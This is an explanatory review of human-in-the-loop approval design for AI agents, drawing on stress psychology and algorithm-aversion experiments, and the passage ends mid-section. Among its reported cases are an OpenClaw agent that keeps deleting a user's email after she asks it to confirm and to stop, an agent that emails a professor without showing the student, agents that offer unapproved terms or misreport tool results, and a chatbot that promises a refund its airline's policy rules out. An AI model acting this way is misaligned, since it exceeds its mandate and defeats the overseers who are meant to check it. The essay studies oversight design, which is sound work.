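# Human-in-the-loop design for AI systems and its use to ease discomfort with unpredictable AI

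## What human-in-the-loop means and what discomfort it is meant to ease

Human-in-the-loop design prevents an automated system from completing chosen steps, such as making a payment, sending an email, issuing a prescription or firing a weapon, until a person approves them. In AI products, it is now used mostly with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as email, files or payments. Designers give two reasons for it. A person who reviews an action before the agent takes it may catch a mistake, and people who know they can refuse should feel more comfortable with a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Either benefit can occur without the other, since people can feel in charge of a system that their decisions barely affect, or be well protected by a check they never hear about.

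### One refund under three arrangements

A shop might use an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent reads each message, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy and writes a reply. If it concludes that the shop owes a refund, it sends the money through the payment system. One customer writes that a $120 coat arrived with a torn lining and asks for a refund.

With a human in the loop, the agent works out the refund and stops at an approval point. An employee, called the approver, sees the proposed payment and approves it, changes the amount or refuses it. With a human on the loop, the agent sends the refund by itself, say after a ten-minute delay, while an employee watches a list of pending payments and can cancel any of them. Under full automation, the agent sends the refund with nobody watching, and the shop learns of the payment from its accounts.

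The difference between these is easiest to see when the employee goes to lunch. The customer has to wait if there is a human in the loop, but with a human on the loop, the money goes out just as it would under full automation.

Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces output by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. They compare the in-the-loop role to a gate and the on-the-loop role to a switch. They also point out that an influential scale of automation levels moves from one role to the other between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves", while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale presents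 this as one more step up in machine authority, but however long the veto window is, the computer still doesn't need the human's approval to act.

The definition doesn't require the person to be careful. An employee who clicks "approve" on every refund without reading it is still in the loop, because no money moves without the click. The definition applies to each step separately, so one system can mix arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Similarly, the shop's agent could answer questions about delivery dates unsupervised but wait for a person's approval before it pays a refund.

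### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The idea of an operator who must prevent unintended harm comes from aviation and the wider study of supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that does the moment-to-moment work. The automation levels just mentioned belong to this tradition.

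The idea of the human in the loop as a person who authorises a grave act comes from the debate over robotic weapons, as does the most quoted set of definitions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, distinguished weapons with a human in the loop, which deliver force "only with a human command", from those with a human on the loop, who can override them, and those with a human out of the loop, which act without any human input. The document also counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. The same concern applies to an employee watching four hundred refunds scroll past. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a legal argument about the US Department of Defense, still uses "in", "on" and "off the loop" in much the same senses.

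In machine learning, the phrase often refers instead to a system that selects the examples it is least certain about and sends them to people to label, so that the next version of the model does better. Other work in this tradition involves people while the system runs. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023), for example, catalogues ways to combine human judgement with the predictions of models whose reliability is limited. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user of an agent now combines roles from all three traditions, since that person has to prevent harm and authorise actions, and may be producing training data with every click. The discussion below covers the decisions people make while a system runs, not the labelling of training data.

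### Why the output is hard to foresee

An AI agent is unpredictable to a user when the user cannot foresee what it will output or do in a given case. This is different from being inaccurate. For example, an agent that refused every refund request would often be wrong but easy to predict.

Some of the unpredictability comes from how language models produce text. The model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely fragment. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each test task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and results still varied. They attribute this to causes such as rounding in the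 arithmetic and changing load on the servers. As an example of inconsistency, they describe an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. They measure consistency on a single task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The airline agent scores 0.04, since *p* is 0.6 or 0.4 depending on which answer was right.

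Open-ended answers add to the unpredictability. A fraud detector's owner knows it will return a score, but the shop's agent can write anything, including a promise the shop never meant to make. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out, and a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay damages. Customers' requests are just as open-ended. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning disrupted many of the 15 models they tested, although the same models handled technical faults such as failed tool calls well.

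People also misjudge what an agent will be good at, because its abilities are uneven in ways that a human colleague's usually are not. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with other language models playing their colleagues. On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were hard for technical reasons and 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. In one task, an agent running a television schedule had to find a new slot for a displaced advertiser. In two of three runs, it wrote a competent email but offered airtime that the sales manager had not yet approved. It got everything right in the other run. The best agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on 84.0% of tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 50.0%.

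The researchers selected those tasks partly because at least one of four strong models had failed them, so the rates would be better on an ordinary day. The pattern of results matters more for the shop than the rates do, because an agent that calculates a refund to the cent may still offer a voucher that only the manager can grant. The average agent outperformed professionals who did the same simulated workdays in every area except discretion.

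Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step goes right 98 times in 100, and the steps are independent, a 20-step task goes right about two times in three. Real steps build on earlier ones, which can make matters worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that call a real tool with the wrong details or misreport what it returned, and these errors then affect the rest of the plan. Suppose the coat customer has two orders and the agent opens the wrong one. It then refunds the wrong amount, emails a confirmation, updates the stock count and closes the complaint, and each action looks sensible on its own.

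### Four sources of discomfort

Discomfort means unease, worry or tension about using a system, which is distinct from a judgement that the system is unreliable. A shopkeeper may believe that the agent gets 99 refunds in 100 right and still dislike leaving it alone overnight. Surveys tend to combine the two. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which its model Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users, lists unreliability as the top concern, at 26.7%, with the loss of human autonomy, which includes AI making decisions without oversight, at 21.9%. A designer needs to separate worries more finely, because an approval point affects some worries differently from others.

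One worry is not knowing what the agent will do next. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. For one task, the agent drew up a useful two-day schedule but also saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning it. Eight of the 20 students remarked on the surprise, though the file did no harm.

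A person may also see exactly what an agent is doing and be unable to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, ran OpenClaw on her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her mail. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. She had perceived control, the belief that she could change what happened, but lacked actual control, the degree to which her decisions did change it. Her instruction was a request to the model, and nothing in the system blocked the deletions until she answered, so by Baum and Laux's definition she was never in the loop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases like this,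 in which an agent continues after its user tries to interrupt it, and cases in which the user regains control only after the consequential action.

Fear of harm that nobody can undo produced the strongest reaction among Pochampally's students. In one task, the agent had to draft and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without showing it to the student first. This task scored 4.65 on a five-point scale of wanting the agent to ask before acting. Picking the right file to hand in for a grade scored only 2.40, although the researchers had rated that task as higher in stakes. There the agent only named a file, and the student could still check it. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who had told it to send the email and still expected it to pause. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the output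 is fine but the user wishes the agent had not acted. However, the email task also scored lowest of the five tasks for success, at 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the displeasure may have been with the result. The email and file tasks also differ in whether another person sees the outcome, and the researchers do not attribute the students' reaction to irreversibility alone.

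The last worry is being blamed for mistakes made with AI. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an engineer says of AI, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong." Engineers there still had to answer for code even though they could no longer fully follow how it was made. Their fear has some basis, since *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI are both responsible for a mistake, observers shift responsibility towards the person. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure. Its example is a nurse, now the human in the loop, whom others fault for not catching a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation.

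An approval point can plausibly ease the first three worries, since it shows the next action, allows a refusal and comes before the money leaves. It may worsen the worry about blame, at least for the approver. If the agent proposes $1,200 for the $120 coat and the employee clicks "approve", the record now has the employee's name on it, which may reassure the shop's owner but worry the employee.

### What designers hear about confidence and anxiety

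People who publish advice on building AI products are confident that human-in-the-loop design is reassuring. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's platform, lists trust among four reasons to add an approval step: "Users feel more confident when they can approve critical actions." Telerik, a vendor of interface components, recommends letting users approve an agent's plan as one of the best ways to get them to trust the agent enough to use it. Gerlach (2026), in *Human in the loop*, an entry in a collection of working practices for software teams, says that customers and colleagues will trust and adopt an AI-assisted process more readily when they know a human is verifying the output. In that case the reassurance would come from someone else's control, so customers might feel it without approving anything themselves.

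*The Trust Stack*, a blog post attached to AI Design Patterns' pattern library, makes the strongest claim about anxiety. It says that having too few checkpoints "creates anxiety", and that having an override changes how users relate to a system even when they do not need it. Shape of AI, another pattern library, says that clear signals and controls "can make users feel safe and in control". Both also warn about friction. Users who expected a finished task may resent finding it stopped halfway, and frequent approval requests cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many similar requests.

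None of these publications compares users with and without an approval step. The closest thing to an observation is in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, by Victor Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow. Yocco describes a healthcare scheduling assistant whose screen did not change for four seconds while participants wondered what it was doing. Yocco writes that splitting the wait into two labelled steps lowered the anxiety they expressed, but gives no figures. The change gave users information but no new power to intervene. For irreversible actions, Yocco recommends a preview that the user must confirm, but reports no result for it.

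Practitioners' experience deserves some weight, and it agrees with what students wanted in *Assistant or Actor?*, where 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. But every student in that study used an agent that did not ask for approval. Their ratings show that they wanted to be asked after going without it, but not how much calmer an "approve" button would have made them. Measuring that would require giving the button to some users and not to others. Psychologists have done something closer to this in experiments on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative.

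## Why being able to intervene can make unpredictability easier to bear

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the best-known experiments in which people could change an algorithm's output. The idea that such a power would calm people is older, and comes from research on stress in which the unpredictable thing was usually a loud noise or an electric shock. Applied to AI agents, the argument goes like this:

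1. People feel uneasy when they cannot foresee what an agent will do.
2. Perceived control makes them less uneasy.
3. An approval point gives them perceived control.
4. So adding an approval point makes people less uneasy.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true, because an approval point gives people a sense of control but also interrupts them and makes them answerable for what they approve. If the interruptions and responsibility add more unease than the sense of control removes, the employee who approves the shop's refunds would be calmer without the button.

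### Stress peaks when a shock is a coin toss

de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, had 45 people play a guessing game with painful consequences. On each of 320 trials, the participant saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Every snake came with an electric shock to the hand, whether or not the guess was right. The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so the players had to keep relearning it. They guessed correctly 68% of the time, and rated their stress every few trials.

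The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was. If someone puts the chance at *p*, their uncertainty about the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 when *p* is 90%, and zero when the shock is certain. Reported stress rose with this uncertainty, even after the researchers allowed for the number of recent shocks. Pupil size and skin conductance, which both reflect bodily arousal, also rose with it. At the start of a trial, people were more aroused if they thought a shock was about 50% likely than if they were nearly sure of getting one.

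de Berker and colleagues also compared this uncertainty with two others: how unsure a person was about the odds, and how unsure they were that the odds would stay the same. Uncertainty about the next outcome predicted stress ratings best, although it was the best model for only an estimated 41% of participants. If the same is true of software, teaching people how often an agent errs may not calm them much, since they still won't know whether it is about to err now.

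The formula is closely related to the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues gave to AI agents, since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). Their inconsistent airline agent has an uncertainty of 0.24, close to the maximum. An agent that gets 99 refunds in 100 right has an uncertainty of about 0.01, and by this measure it should hardly bother anyone. A shopkeeper may still worry about it, because the one it gets wrong could be for $12,000. We can learn little about that worry from the snake game, which varied the chance of a shock but not its severity.

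*Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* also links uncertainty to stress. It reports stronger stress responses to an uncertain drop than to a standard test in which people put a hand in cold water while someone watches. But the two tests differ in many ways besides uncertainty, so the snake game is better evidence for the first premise.

In that game, though, players were uncertain only about pain. Many of an AI agent's surprises are harmless or even welcome. The experiment supports the claim that unpredictability is unpleasant when one possible outcome is bad, which is narrower than the claim that people dislike unpredictable software.

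### The noise button that almost nobody pressed

David Glass and Jerome Singer's *Urban Stress* (1972) collects the best-known evidence that perceived control reduces stress. Participants in their experiments did simple tasks while hearing loud bursts of noise at irregular intervals. The researchers showed some of them a button that would end the noise, but asked them not to use it unless they had to. Almost nobody pressed it, so people with and without the button heard the same noise. Afterwards, those with the button made several times as many attempts at unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading.

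In an experiment by Geer, Davison and Gatchel (1970), participants received ten six-second shocks and pressed a switch as each one began. The researchers then told half of them that they could shorten the next ten shocks by pressing fast enough, and told the others only that the shocks would be shorter. The later shocks all lasted three seconds, regardless of how fast anyone pressed. Participants who believed they were shortening the shocks had smaller skin-conductance responses when a shock began. Both groups expected shorter shocks, so the difference seems to come from the belief about control.

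Miller's *Controllability and human stress* (1979), a review of this research, concluded that even control that people have but don't use seems to lower arousal, though it also found weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Under Miller's "minimax hypothesis", people who control an unpleasant event believe there is a limit to how bad it can get, because they attribute their relief to their own response, which they can count on. People without control have no such guarantee. This would explain why an unused button helps, since the listener would press it before the noise became unbearable. Similarly, a shop owner who can halt the refund agent may feel that their ability to step in limits any losses, but it does so only if they would notice the losses in time.

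In *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors*, Collins, Baum and Singer tested control that people had to exercise repeatedly. Participants did mental arithmetic aloud for 21 minutes while hearing eight-second bursts of 95-decibel noise, in some cases with a strobe light flashing about two feet from their heads. Some could stop the bursts by keying in a sequence of numbers. The researchers told others that a sequence would work, but none did. In a proofreading task afterwards, people with complete control found 59.6% of the errors and people with no control found 49.0%. On a letter-prediction task that they could quit at any time, those with control persisted for 165 seconds and those without for 85. Adrenaline also rose more in people without control.

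Some participants faced both the noise and the light but could stop only the noise. They persisted for 120 seconds, compared with 67 for people who could stop neither, and did not differ significantly from those who could stop both. This is encouraging for designers who can require approval for only some of an agent's actions. However, Collins and colleagues report the same persistence times and test statistic for two different comparisons (complete control versus none, and one stressor versus two), so at least one of those results is probably a mistake.

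Like Geer's participants, the people in Collins's no-control condition had a control that did nothing. They kept trying it and the noise kept going, whereas Geer's participants saw the shocks get shorter, as promised. A false belief in control seems to help only while events appear to confirm it. Summer Yue, whose agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop, was in the same position as Collins's participants.

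More recent studies also found that control helps, but more with some effects than others. *Will it hurt less if I believe I can control it?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 64 healthy men to painful electric stimuli that they either could or could not control. The men without control felt more helpless (by 1.43 standard deviations) and found the stimuli more unpleasant (by 1.03) and more painful (by 0.58). Outside the laboratory, *Human response to environmental noise*, a survey of 1,015 people, found that perceived control over aircraft noise predicted some of its effects better than the actual noise level did, but was unrelated to others. The survey doesn't show whether feeling in control made people less bothered or the reverse.

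Most approval points show users what the agent is about to do and let them refuse it. Geer and Maisel (1972) tested the effects of prediction and control separately, using photographs of people who had died violently. Some students could end each photograph with a button, some knew how long it would last but could not end it, and some had neither the button nor this knowledge. The students with the button reacted less to the photographs, while those who only knew what was coming reacted more strongly as they waited. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a warning makes the wait better or worse, so a designer shouldn't assume that a preview will calm users who can't act on what it shows.

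### Interface controls with no effect

The third premise is that an approval point makes people feel in control. The closest evidence comes from controls that don't work. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York City deactivated its pedestrian crossing buttons long ago and that many office thermostats are probably fake. It also mentions a suggestion that such buttons still affect the people who press them.

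Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied this with social media feeds, where users can rarely tell whether a setting has worked. They gave some viewers a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in their feed were. The slider worked for some of these viewers and shuffled the posts at random for others. Viewers with a slider were more satisfied with their feed than those without one, whether or not it worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

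However, the effect nearly disappeared when several of the same researchers tried to reproduce it. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference between any two conditions was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds also found almost no difference on average.

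Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason for the gap. The original study showed people ten posts at a time, so moving even the fake slider was useful because it brought up new posts. In the new study, people could get more posts by scrolling. If this is right, part of the original effect came from a real benefit rather than a feeling of control.

Only about 30% of people in the main experiment who had a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, whether the slider was real or fake. The researchers estimate that using the fake slider raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. In the follow-up, people with a slider felt more in control even if they never touched it, but they didn't enjoy the feed any more than people without one. In the noise experiments, by contrast, an unused button helped. This is probably because a Twitter feed contains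 little that people need protection from, so knowing they could change it brought no relief. An agent that can spend money is more like the noise, because people may need protection from what it does.

Psychologists have long believed that making a choice can create an illusion of control. In 1975, Ellen Langer found that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted far more money to sell it than people who had been handed one. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected this effect to be robust, but across 17 experiments they found that choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it really did make one more likely. In the exceptions, some people already believed that the identical options were different and chose accordingly. These experiments measured what people expected to happen, not how calm they felt, but they are evidence against the idea that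 any prompt offering a choice will make people feel in charge. An employee who has to click "continue" after every refund, with no sign that clicking anything else would matter, may not feel any control.

Real changes to an interface can increase the feeling of control. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, found that small changes to the TikTok feed could strengthen users' sense of agency, the feeling that they are the ones causing what happens. But the more effective changes tended to feel more intrusive. Users' favourite was a feed divided into pages, which had subtler measured effects.

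This evidence supports a weaker version of the third premise: an approval point will probably make people feel in control if they use it and can see that it changes something. Adding a fake control to calm people down would be dishonest, and the evidence doesn't support it, since the fake slider barely worked.

### When control makes people more anxious

Users who have control over a system can also feel responsible for its results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when a feed didn't match what users expected from their settings, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings worked at random. Someone who blames themselves for a dull Twitter feed may be much more upset by a mistaken payment.

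Control can also be hard work. In a 1958 experiment, Joseph Brady and colleagues put monkeys in pairs and gave one of each pair a lever that postponed electric shocks to both. Only these "executive" monkeys developed ulcers. But the experiment had a serious flaw, because the researchers had given the lever to the monkeys that pressed fastest in an earlier test, and those animals may have been more prone to ulcers anyway. When Jay Weiss (1971) assigned rats at random, the ones with control had fewer ulcers than their helpless partners. But Weiss also found that the rats with control did worse than the helpless ones if the response that ended the shocks also delivered a brief shock.

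Weiss concluded that stress depends on how often an animal has to respond and on whether it gets a clear signal that responding has worked. Approving refunds can be stressful for both reasons, because an employee may have to make hundreds of decisions a day and rarely find out which were right.

Experiments on people suggest that moderate effort to exercise control is tolerable. Solomon, Holmes and McCaul (1980) threatened people with shocks that they could avoid by doing well on a task. An easy task lowered their physiological arousal, but a hard one left it about as high as having no control. Collins's participants, however, benefited from control even though they had to key in a sequence for every burst of noise while doing arithmetic. They did this 18 times in 21 minutes and knew at once whether it had worked.

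People may also feel unfit to make the decision. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) compared American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who usually made that decision themselves, expressed more negative feelings than the French parents, whose doctors usually made it. In follow-up experiments, people who imagined having to make the choice felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making it, but they were still reluctant to give it up. Relying on what users ask for is therefore risky, because people may demand an approval step and feel worse once they have it.

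The minimax hypothesis can account for this. Control calms people if they think their own response is their most dependable protection. A patient who trusts the surgeon more than themselves would not be calmed by the option to take over the operation. By the same reasoning, an approval point should reassure a bookkeeper checking an agent's payments more than a customer asked to approve the agent's reading of tax law.

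### How far a shock resembles an AI agent

The laboratory controls were mostly stop buttons. Glass and Singer's noise continued until someone stopped it, so in Baum and Laux's terms, their participants were on the loop. None of the stress experiments above required the participant's permission before delivering a noise or shock. The research is therefore more direct evidence for giving people a way to stop an agent than for making the agent wait for approval.

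An approval point could be more reassuring than a stop button because it comes before the harm and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. But someone has to respond every time. The people who felt better because of a noise button they never pressed were reassured without having to do anything. The shop's owner, who knows that an employee checks every refund, is more like them than the employee who does the checking.

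Stopping a painful noise also takes no judgement, because wanting it to stop can't be a mistake. Someone reviewing an AI's refunds has to decide whether a refund is right, and refusing a good one annoys a customer. Having to make that decision could itself cause anxiety, and the noise and shock experiments didn't involve decisions of this kind.

The experiments were also short, and many of them measured sweating or proofreading instead of asking people how uneasy they felt. Someone using an AI agent may have months to find out whether the "approve" button is any use. A 21-minute session can't show whether that experience would strengthen the reassurance or destroy it.

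The laboratory results should carry over best where the user fears a specific harm, can easily recognise it and can prevent it with one click. The students who were upset when an agent emailed their professor without asking are a good example. With a draft and a "send" button, they could have checked a message they were well able to judge, knowing that nothing could go out until they pressed send. An employee who has to approve four hundred refunds in one morning has much less reason to feel reassured by an approval button.

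## Experiments in which people could change an algorithm's output

In forecasting experiments, people used an imperfect algorithm far more often when they could alter its output. They had to decide how far to rely on the algorithm's answers, as someone approving an AI agent's proposals does, whereas people stopping a noise have no such decision to make. It is less clear whether being able to alter the output also made them feel calmer, because the researchers rarely asked.

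### Adjusting forecasts of test scores

In earlier work on algorithm aversion, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that most people would rely on a statistical model's forecasts if they knew nothing about its record. Once people had seen the model make mistakes, they were much more likely to prefer a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the model outperform the human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers tested whether letting people change the model's answers would reduce this aversion.

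In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, as a percentile from 1 to 100. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that a statistical model used the same nine facts and missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then assigned each person to one of four groups:

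- The first group chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own.
- The second group had the same choice, but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
- The third group could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount.
- The fourth group made no such choice. They saw every forecast from the model and could follow it as much or as little as they liked.

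Only 32% of people who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust every forecast and 73% of those who could overrule ten. The groups that could make changes were also more accurate because more of them used the model, not because they were better forecasters.

People in the first group could reject the model only as a whole, before seeing any of its forecasts. They had no say in individual cases. A shop would put its employees in the same position if it asked them whether to switch on the refund agent but didn't let them correct particular refunds.

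An early draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, describes a second version of this experiment, in which 1,040 people recruited online ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 75% of those who could move each forecast by up to five ranks and 77% of those who could overrule ten forecasts. However, those who could overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate than those who could change nothing, partly because they made large changes to the forecasts they overruled. Of all these arrangements, overruling selected forecasts is the most like refusing some of an agent's actions.

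### How little control was enough

In their next experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues gave 816 people online the same test-score task but varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could not adjust the forecasts, 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those limited to 5, and 68% of those limited to 2. The three groups that could adjust the forecasts did not differ significantly from each other.

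Adjusting forecasts by two percentiles can do little to improve a model with an average error of 17.5 percentiles, and it was unlikely to earn participants more money. They received 50 cents if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and 10 cents less for each further 5, so an average error of 17.5 earned 20 cents. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the error to about 15.5 at best, which also earned 20 cents. Few participants probably worked this out, but most didn't use all the control they had. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average, and those with a limit of 10 moved them by 5.00. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily greater control.

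A company that wants its staff to follow a good forecasting model can use this result, since a tight limit on changes keeps people close to the model without putting them off. With an AI agent, the same result is a reason for caution. If people's willingness to use a system barely depends on how much control they have, designers can't use that willingness to judge whether people have enough control. For example, employees who could change each refund by no more than $2 might be about as willing to use the agent as employees who could change it by $10, but neither group could stop it from refunding $1,200 for the $120 coat.

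### Satisfaction before and after mistakes

In the third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts and asked how they felt about the process. Half had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. The two groups that could make adjustments were about equally satisfied with the process, and both were more satisfied than the group that couldn't. Confidence that the process had worked well hardly differed among the three groups.

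People who could freely adjust the model's forecasts had real control, since their changes decided their pay, but those changes made the forecasts slightly worse. They were still happier with the process than people who had to accept the forecasts, even though they made larger errors and earned an average of 18 cents instead of 19.

The researchers then told everyone how far off their forecasts had been, and let them choose a method for ten more. Over 80% of people in every group kept using the model in some way. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. People may give up control more readily after having had some. But those who had only watched the model hadn't made any forecasts, so they had no feedback on their own performance to compare with the model's.

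In the draft, Dietvorst and colleagues also reported that control made people more tolerant of errors. After learning how they had done, only the people who had to accept the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident. The later version omits this claim. Before giving their second ratings, people had also read about two other forecasting methods, so the researchers could not tell whether the errors or the comparison had changed the ratings. The experiments therefore don't show whether people who approve an agent's actions would stay comfortable with the agent after it makes a mistake.

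### Why willingness to use a system is not calm

The main result in these experiments is which forecasts people chose to decide their bonus. That choice shows which option they preferred, but not how they felt while using it. People can choose an option that makes them uncomfortable, as many people who are afraid of flying do when they buy plane tickets.

People who feel no unease about algorithms could still have good reason to prefer an adjustable model, because they can leave a forecast alone unless they think they can improve it. People also like being able to adjust another person's forecasts. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a previous participant's forecasts instead of a model's. When participants could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share who chose the other person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose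 the model's rose from 46% to 69%. The similar increases suggest that people want to be able to correct any adviser they expect to make mistakes, so these results are only weak evidence that control relieves a specific discomfort with machines.

Satisfaction is closer to what a designer wants to know, but people can be satisfied with a procedure and still find it tense. These tasks also gave participants little reason to be tense, because a bad guess about a stranger's test score cost them a few cents online or a few dollars in the laboratory.

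None of the 20 students who tried OpenClaw ruled out using it, although nine would have kept it to low-risk personal tasks. Yet 18 thought the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and on average the students leaned towards agreeing that they would hesitate to use it with their real accounts (3.85 out of 5). One told Pochampally and colleagues that "it was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". A study that recorded only whether the students would use the agent would have missed most of this unease.

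### Changing an answer compared with understanding it

If people avoid algorithms because they can't see how the algorithms work, explaining them might reduce that avoidance as much as letting people change the output. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested both at once. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the time, the type of day and the weather. Participants could use a model whose predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average.

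Some participants could only accept or reject the model's predictions, some could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely. About half of each group also saw graphs of how the model worked, such as how its prediction changed with temperature. The model was simple enough that the graphs showed exactly how it calculated its predictions.

Of the 180 people who had to decide whether to use the model, more again chose it if they could adjust its predictions (73.9%) than if they could not (51.1%). Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that was not significant. The graphs also didn't change the effect of being able to adjust the predictions.

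People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, by about 7 bicycles on average, but this difference wasn't significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so the graphs may have helped a little. Participants saw the graphs only before they began, and the graphs described the model in general instead of explaining each prediction. An approval screen usually shows the particular action an agent is about to take, and this experiment didn't test the effect of showing people that kind of information.

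People who could adjust the model's predictions freely had the lowest average error, at 100 bicycles, compared with 109.5 for those with a limit and 128.3 for those who could change nothing. The difference may not be due to unlimited control, which had done worse in Dietvorst's third experiment, because everyone who could adjust freely saw the model's predictions, while people in the other two groups saw none if they declined to use the model. Only 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

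Explanations may improve people's decisions without making people more satisfied. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) had people adjust sales forecasts using one of three designs. Showing a forecast's parts, such as its weekly and yearly cycles, reduced harmful adjustments, but people were most satisfied with the design that did not show them. People who could adjust each part separately made the most damaging changes.

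Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, found something similar when people judged plans written by a language model. Explanations helped people evaluate the plans accurately but had little effect on trust. Revising the plan showed some potential to increase trust but didn't make people significantly better at evaluating plans. In both studies, the features that helped people judge the output were different from those that made them like or trust the system. Designers who add an explanation to an approval screen should therefore not expect it to improve both judgment and trust.

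### Approving an agent's plans and actions

Results are less encouraging when people approve an agent's actions than when they adjust a forecast. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could control each action, some could do both, and some neither. Those who controlled the actions saw each one before the assistant took it, and could click "Proceed", give feedback or specify a different action.

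The researchers compared having a real approval point with having none and found no significant difference in trust between the groups. Control also didn't significantly change scores on one of their trust scales, which covered how understandable and predictable people found the assistant.

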